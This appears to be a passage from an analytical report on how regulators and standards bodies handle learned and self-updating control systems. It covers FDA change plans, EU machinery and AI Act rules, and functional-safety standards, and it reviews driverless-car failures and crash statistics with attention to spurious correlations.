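The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device in advance. Congress gave it this power in December 2022, and the agency completed its guidance for AI in December 2024. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan together with the device. If the FDA accepts both, the manufacturer can later make the changes in the plan without a new application. Any other change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness still needs FDA review.

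A plan has three parts. For example, the maker of an insulin pump might expect to retrain its glucose forecasting model when new sensors come on the market.

1. The description of modifications states which parts of the model may change and for which sensors.
2. The modification protocol sets out the data for training and testing, the retraining method, the pass marks, and how the company will install an update.
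3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including how several changes might act together.

The guidance covers both updates that engineers install and updates that software makes automatically. An update may go to every device or only to one hospital or patient. A plan can therefore cover some self-updating models, if the FDA accepts the limits and the tests.

A plan's pass marks matter a lot. Prendin and colleagues' two glucose networks had almost the same forecasting error, but one had wrongly learned that insulin raises blood glucose. A plan that tested only forecasting error would let the manufacturer install either network. To exclude the faulty one, the plan would also need to test how the forecast responds to a change in the insulin dose, and the manufacturer would have to think of that test before the FDA reviewed the plan.

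The FDA has also cleared a controller that adapts continuously. The iLet insulin pump from Beta Bionics, cleared in May 2023, starts from the user's body weight and then adjusts its dosing to that person's needs. The FDA assessed the method of adaptation and does not approve each user's settings. The FAA thinks regulators would have to take the same approach to self-updating models in aircraft. The main trial lasted 13 weeks, so it gives limited evidence of how the algorithm adapts over several years. Still, the iLet shows that a regulator can accept adaptation in a safety-critical loop when the task is narrow and the device can be tried on people under supervision.

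### European machinery

Forklifts and factory robots come under European machinery law. The 2006 directive that still governs them has no provisions on machine learning. Its replacement, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and deals with machines that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Its main requirements for them are:

- The manufacturer's risk assessment has to include foreseeable hazards from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour.
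- The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even in a learning phase, if the change could create a hazard.
- The system has to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the records must last for a year.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

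The third requirement restricts learning without banning it. For example, a forklift that travels at 4 metres per second, brakes at 4 metres per second squared and has a half-second delay needs 4 metres to stop, 2 during the delay and 2 while braking. If it updated its stored deceleration to 8 after a few misleading measurements, it would start to brake 3 metres from an obstacle, a metre too late. A manufacturer could meet the requirement by letting the stored figure fall but never rise above 4. EASA would exclude the updating altogether.

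The regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components whose self-evolving behaviour uses machine learning, but it does not define "self-evolving". The term could cover only models that change in service, in which case a frozen obstacle detector could avoid compulsory independent assessment. It could also cover any behaviour that a model learned in training. This broader reading seems better for safety, because the warehouse detector that relied on floor markings was frozen.

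### The AI Act and its postponement

Article 15 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that "continue to learn" to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs ("feedback loops"). The detector that labelled its own images and grew more confident in the floor marking is an example.

The provision does not cover every feedback problem in a control system. A frozen controller that brakes because its own brake light is on also feeds its output back into its input. Since it no longer learns, only the article's general requirement for accuracy and robustness applies to it.

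Article 43 has a provision similar to the FDA's change plans. If a system keeps learning after its first assessment, changes that the developer specified in advance and documented do not count as a substantial modification, so they do not require a new assessment. Developers can usually carry out the assessment themselves for safety components used in road traffic and in water, gas or electricity supply. Products such as medical devices follow the procedure in their own sector's law, which often involves an independent body.

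These duties are not yet in force, because an amendment postponed them in July 2026 (the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, reports a delay of 16 months for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include traffic and utilities, and 12 months for products in Annex I. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

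The amendment also stopped most high-risk rules from applying directly to machinery. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that manufacturers would otherwise have had to comply with two overlapping laws. The European Commission must now add the relevant health and safety requirements to the machinery regulation, and they should apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission may also limit the Act's application in some other areas where product laws already contain specific rules for AI, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

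European trade unions object to the change for machinery. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. Ståhl and Romani argue that the amendment leaves such systems without equivalent AI-specific rules until the Commission acts, and that the transferred safeguards could be weaker.

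The gap in time is smaller than this suggests. Under the amended timetable, the AI Act's duties for products would not have applied before 2 August 2028, so the transfer causes no further delay for machinery if the Commission meets its deadline. The duties would still start a year later than under the original Act. The machinery regulation will require some of the records that the forklift in the example lacks, at least if its detector counts as self-evolving. But under that provision, only national authorities that give reasons for their request are entitled to the records, so a workers' safety representative would have no right to them.

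The unions' concern about content is stronger, because the machinery regulation has no counterpart to the AI Act's detailed rules on training data, which matter most for spurious correlations. Manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani point out that a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not contain. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and the state of science until harmonised standards exist.

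### Functional-safety standards

Standards bodies describe good practice for manufacturers, assessors and courts, but do not approve products. The second edition of IEC 61508, the basic standard for programmable safety systems, dates from 2010. At safety integrity levels 2 to 4, it advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults and against software that reconfigures itself while running. Neither recommendation specifically addresses trained neural networks, but a self-updating model is hard to reconcile with the advice against self-reconfiguring software.

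IEC 61508 also requires engineers to analyse the impact of every software change and repeat the checks on the parts it affects. This works well for a program with separate modules, but retraining may affect the whole network.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, sorts AI by how a safety system uses it and by how well existing methods can assure it. A learned obstacle detector that triggers the brakes belongs to the most demanding kind of use. A learned route planner needs much less scrutiny if a separate safety function reliably prevents it from causing harm, as in Winther and Fredriksen's better case. For assurance, the report has three classes:

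- Class I: engineers can apply existing functional-safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but additional methods can provide the missing evidence.
- Class III: no known set of methods provides enough evidence.

The report discusses changes in data and in the relationships a model has learned, but it gives guidance rather than requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing it into a technical specification, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples.

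ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 for cars in December 2024. It supplements ISO 26262, which covers faults, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise even when everything works as designed. A shortcut is a hazard of the second kind, because the car can brake for the wrong reason while the camera, computer and network all work perfectly. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for an assurance argument from the manufacturer and sets requirements for training and test data and for monitoring after release. It does not replace vehicle approval, which a public authority grants in Europe. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars.

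### Representative data and misleading cues

The legal provisions above do not name spurious correlation as something a developer has to rule out. They approach it mainly through the data.

| Rules | Model that changes in service | Who decides | What bears on spurious correlation | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap | Research topic | FAA, project by project | Operating conditions, tests, bias in data | Version I, not binding |
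| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Excluded for now | Aviation authorities | Representative data, tests of generalisation | Draft |
| FDA change plans | Allowed within an accepted plan | FDA, in advance | Data and pass marks in the plan | In use |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Allowed if changes cannot create hazards | Independent body for self-evolving safety functions | General risk assessment | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
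| EU AI Act | Allowed, with control of feedback loops | Developer or independent body | Representative data, checks for bias | High-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| IEC 61508 | Advice against self-reconfiguring software at levels 2 to 4 | Safety assessor | General verification | In use |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Monitoring after release | Manufacturer, then vehicle authority where approval is required | Data requirements, assurance argument | In use, voluntary |

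The AI Act requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative". EASA's requirements are similar. In a paper for an Asia-Pacific conference in September, EASA (2026) suggested that authorities ask applicants how they selected and labelled their data, how they verified that the model generalises, and how they will detect drift in the data after approval.

Representative data can still contain a spurious correlation. The forklift's detector learned to follow the hatching from images that accurately represented the first warehouse. Group-balanced training corrects this by using images of obstacles on bare floor far more often than such obstacles occur in practice, so an inspector who insisted on realistic proportions in the training data would forbid it.

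The two aims are compatible if the rules apply to different data. Engineers can balance the training data, use a representative test set to estimate how often the system will fail, and use a third set to test what happens when a suspected cue changes. EASA's demand for independence between data sets helps only if "independent" means more than having no images in common, because two sets from the same warehouse would still share its floor markings.

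Checks for bias could also catch reliance on spurious correlations if assessors read "bias" broadly. EASA's earlier guidance lists bias in data, unintended behaviour and the limits of human understanding among the main challenges of machine learning. A model's dependence on a floor marking could fall under any of the three. An assessor could therefore ask about it, but this wording does not require a developer to search for such cues or to test the model with them changed.

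### Stale models and hurried updates

The practical case for freezing a model is strong because assessors know what they are approving, all copies behave alike, and investigators can rerun the same model after an accident. But roads, sensors and patients change while the model does not. Frequent updates keep a model closer to current conditions but leave less time to examine each version.

Updating a model more often keeps its training data more recent, but it also creates more chances to release a serious fault. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector loses 0.2 percentage points of accuracy for every month after its training data were collected. If each version takes six months to assess and is then used for six months, its data are 6 to 12 months old in service, and the average loss is 1.8 points. If each stage takes one month instead, the average loss is 0.3 points. But if every release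 has a 1% chance of containing a serious new fault that the assessors miss, the chance of at least one such fault in a year rises from 2% with two releases to 11% with twelve. A one-month assessment would probably miss more faults than a six-month one, which would further increase the risk of frequent updates.

Frequent updates require more testing as well. It takes 30,000 error-free trials to support an error rate below 1 in 10,000, so twelve versions a year would need 360,000 if earlier results did not count. But the FAA also sees an advantage in frequent updates, because the in-service data that developers collect for them can reveal deficiencies quickly.

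Updating a model is also less effective against shortcuts than against ordinary drift, because an update removes the fault only if the correlation doesn't hold in the new data or engineers have identified the cue.

A badly chosen pass mark can even block the correction. Suppose a change plan allows any new detector that scores at least 95% on held-out images from the first warehouse. A detector that still relies on the marking passes, but the corrected one scores 90% and fails. If the plan instead requires at least 85% in each of the four combinations of obstacle and marking, the corrected detector passes. The original fails because it misclassifies every image in two of those combinations.

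The case for learning in service is strongest when conditions change faster than regulators can approve updates. If a control surface loses most of its effect in flight, there is no time to install new software, and people's insulin needs vary too much for one fixed setting. In both cases engineers can limit adaptation to a few quantities with a known physical meaning. EASA's exclusion gives up these benefits for now, which is reasonable while nobody can show how to assure a large network that keeps learning in service. The exclusion is harder to justify for a single parameter with fixed bounds. Regulators could distinguish the two cases by how far an update can change the system's behaviour.

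## What deployed systems show about reliability

Some faults get through approval, so regulators also learn from failures in service. Driverless cars have the fullest public record, partly because US operators must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator. The public evidence does not establish that a learned shortcut caused any of the road failures described below. Some resulted largely from responses that engineers had programmed, and the others remain at least partly unexplained.

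### Programmed assumptions in two crashes

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour (71 km/h). The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's logs to reconstruct how the car's software had classified her and predicted her path.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
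|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
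| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was usually to continue along the lane. But whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that the woman was walking across the road.

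The car was about 50 metres away when the software first classified her as a bicycle. It could have stopped in about 42 metres within the software's braking limits, so a correct prediction at that moment could have prevented the crash.

The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before it happened. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms. The human operator was supposed to take over during that second, but she had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. By the end of the delay, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its limits. It began to slow the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make a collision less severe.

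Uber's engineers had also designed the software to assign no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crossing. This rule probably mattered less than the discarded positions, since the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. The NTSB also criticised Uber's weak oversight of its operators and its decision to remove a second operator from the car.

The NTSB's timeline does not show why the classification kept changing. The training data may have contained few people pushing bicycles, or the classifier may have relied on a misleading cue, but both are guesses. The programmed assumption that traffic follows its lane has the same weakness as a learned shortcut, because it holds for most road users but not for someone crossing. The difference is that investigators could identify the assumption and Uber could change it. After the crash, Uber altered the software to keep an object's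 previous positions when its classification changed.

A driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, also responded wrongly to a misclassification. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The car hit her and stopped, then pulled over and dragged her about 6 metres. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles that November and explained in its filing that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and therefore tried to leave the traffic lane. This does not explain why the software misclassified the collision.

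### School buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and stay stopped while children get on or off. In autumn 2025, driverless taxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, sometimes stopped for a bus and then drove past it. Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already included features to keep the taxis from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and it then sometimes calculated that a waiting taxi was in the bus's way and moved the taxi on.

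The fault therefore came from a new prediction method combined with an older priority. Waymo did not say whether the new method was a learned model, or what in these scenes caused the wrong prediction. A learned model could have relied on a misleading cue, such as the position of a stopped car relative to a bus, but nothing in the filing confirms this.

Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after Waymo completed the update.

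These later incidents do not all have the same explanation. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. The taxi stopped and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

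The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, but human error clearly contributed. A simple count of violations would group this incident with those from the previous autumn. The count also depends on how far the fleet drives near school buses, so the count alone is not enough to determine how much the update helped.

### Closed lanes and flooded roads

Waymo's taxis also drove into freeway construction zones in 2026. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists six incidents in Phoenix in April in which taxis drove past ramp-closure signs. On 18 May, seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed lanes. Waymo said its software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

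The two explanations require different repairs. If the software recognised the zone but gave it too little priority, the fault was in how it chose an action. If it did not recognise the zone, the training data may have contained too few such scenes, or a model may have relied on a cue that was missing here, such as a familiar arrangement of cones. Waymo changed both the recognition and the priorities, and all its driverless vehicles had the new software by 29 June.

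The incidents continued, with eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips throughout the United States. The new recall covered 4,488 vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents and was still working on a permanent remedy.

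The evidence is somewhat clearer for a recall over flooding. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo taxi that reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road on 20 April. The software detected that the water might be impassable but only slowed the taxi and kept driving, so the fault was in its response. Waymo has not explained whether that response was learned or programmed. It temporarily restricted where and in what weather its taxis could drive.

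### Crash rates against human drivers

These failures occurred in a fleet with a good overall crash record. Waymo compares its crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, reported a separate comparison for July 2021 to December 2024 in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*.

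| Study and outcome | Driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: serious injury or death | 271.3 million | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Waymo: any injury | 271.3 million | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| IIHS: crashes that people would typically report to police | About 50 million | 64 | 200 | 68% | 59–75% |

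Some counts are calculated from the published percentages. The intervals reflect only chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes. They are calculated as if the human crash rates were known exactly and the crashes were independent.

Waymo took its own crash data from the reports it must send to NHTSA, and the human crash rates from police records in the same cities. It adjusted the human rates to match the areas where its taxis drive most. It also raised the human injury-crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

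IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS did the analysis independently of Waymo but used the company's crash reports. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Di Lillo and colleagues that used liability insurance claims and also found substantial reductions.

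Together, these studies make it likely that Waymo's taxis crash much less often than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. The studies do not show this for freeways, which Waymo left out of its human benchmarks and where the taxis entered construction zones. According to Quartz (2026), the taxis also drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The results do not apply to other companies, because IIHS could obtain mileage only for Waymo.

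### Learned controllers in industry

Learned controllers have also done well in some industrial plants. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo and colleagues at DeepMind and partner companies tested a controller for the cooling equipment at two commercial sites. It cut energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. In early 2022, a reinforcement learning controller from Yokogawa, a Japanese company, ran part of a chemical plant for 35 days. The plant's owner formally adopted it the following year.

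The developers themselves reported these results, and neither test was long enough to measure the rate of rare failures. The conditions were also easier than on a road, because temperatures in a large plant usually change slowly enough for a conventional controller to take over.

### How an average can hide a rare failure

Suppose a driverless fleet relies on a shortcut that fails only in an unusual combination of light and road markings. The combination occurs in 1 mile out of 10,000, and in those miles the fleet has one injury crash per 1,000 miles. This would add 0.1 injury crashes per million miles overall, raising Waymo's rate from 0.67 to 0.77 and reducing its advantage over human drivers from 82% to 80%.

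Such a small change could easily go unnoticed. But in the unusual conditions, the fleet would crash about 265 times as often as human drivers do on average. Over 271.3 million miles, the shortcut would cause 27 injury crashes. The fleet would still prevent far more injuries than the shortcut causes, so whether passengers should accept it is a separate question.

A fault can also leave the average crash rate unchanged. The closed-lane incidents that Waymo reported in autumn 2026 involved no collisions, so they would not have affected its crash rate even if the comparison had included freeways. If a particular kind of failure had not occurred in 271.3 million miles, the 3/N rule would support only the claim that its rate is below about one in 90 million miles.

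Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than expected, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes made up 88 of its 183 injury crashes. Collision Repair Mag reports that IIHS found Waymo vehicles rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did, so in most of the 88 the other vehicle probably ran into the Waymo vehicle.

A taxi that braked for a shadow or another misleading cue could contribute to such a crash. The published counts do not show how often taxis braked unnecessarily. Auto Service World reports that Waymo's vehicle was the likely main contributor in about 14% of the crashes that IIHS studied, but such a judgement could attribute a crash to the following driver even if the taxi had braked for a misleading cue.

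### The same fault in every vehicle

Human drivers make many of their mistakes independently, whereas vehicles with the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same situation. Suppose 1 in 1,000 drivers would misread a particular arrangement of cones and enter a closed lane. Among 4,488 drivers, four or five would do so. If instead 1 in 1,000 software versions makes this mistake, and 4,488 vehicles all run the same version, the long-run average is the same, but with nearly every version no vehicles enter the lane, and with an occasional one all 4,488 do.

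Seven taxis entered closed lanes on 18 May, which shows how this can happen. Shared faults also make the intervals in the crash table too narrow, because one fault could cause many crashes within a few days.

Total mileage is also weaker evidence about the current software than it appears, because Waymo's taxis accumulated their 271.3 million miles on many versions. The school-bus fault appeared only with the August 2025 release, so earlier driving could not have revealed it.

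Companies can limit the damage by installing a new version on a few vehicles first, but this works better for common faults than for rare ones. If a fault causes an incident once in 10 million miles, a trial of 1 million miles has only about a 10% chance of revealing it. Waymo identified the first known school-bus incident on 22 September, after it had installed the release widely.

Shared software makes repairs faster. Once Waymo had a correction for the school-bus fault, it updated all 3,067 vehicles in 12 days. No regulator could retrain thousands of human drivers that quickly. But the speed helps only if engineers have found the right cause, and later incidents with school buses and construction zones leave doubt about whether they had.

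### Why causes are hard to establish

To show that a shortcut caused a failure, investigators need the sensor recordings and the exact software version so they can rerun the scene with only the suspected cue changed. The training data would help explain how the model came to rely on the cue. Without the model, investigators may know that it misclassified something but cannot test why.

The Tempe investigation had unusually complete data. Uber gave NTSB investigators the sensor recordings, classifications and predicted paths, and replayed the events for them. Even so, the timeline records the classifier's outputs but does not explain them. Access to the control method does not always settle its role in an accident either. After the X-15-3 accident, analysts continued to disagree about how much the adaptive controller had contributed.

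Manufacturers sometimes lack complete records. When NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system in April 2024, it found that Tesla received data mainly from crashes that had triggered devices such as airbags. Airbags deploy in only about 18% of the crashes in US police records. NHTSA's main finding was that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, which is a design weakness but not evidence of a learned shortcut.

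Companies can also file a recall without fully explaining the defect. NHTSA's form has a field for the cause, which Waymo left blank in its filings on school buses, flooding and construction zones. Waymo described part of the mechanism elsewhere in the school-bus filing, but listed only possible mechanisms in the construction-zone filing. NHTSA did ask for more information about the flooding recall, but its request concerned the missing description of a permanent remedy.

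Near misses are harder to find than crashes because the federal reporting order covers collisions. NHTSA began its first school-bus investigation after a media report, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Many school buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, but few other road users do. IIHS researchers called for better federal reporting requirements after their study (ConsumerAffairs, 2026).

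Investigations also take longer than the time between software updates. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Waymo will probably have replaced the software several times by then, so investigators will need an archived copy of the version involved. With a self-updating model, each vehicle would also have to save its own parameters from just before the incident.

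The clearest examples of learned shortcuts come from research. Kauffmann and colleagues could trace a COVID-19 classifier's errors to text on X-rays because they had the model and the images. Outside investigators rarely have that much access to a commercial control system, so the lack of confirmed cases in accident records is weak evidence that shortcuts seldom cause failures.
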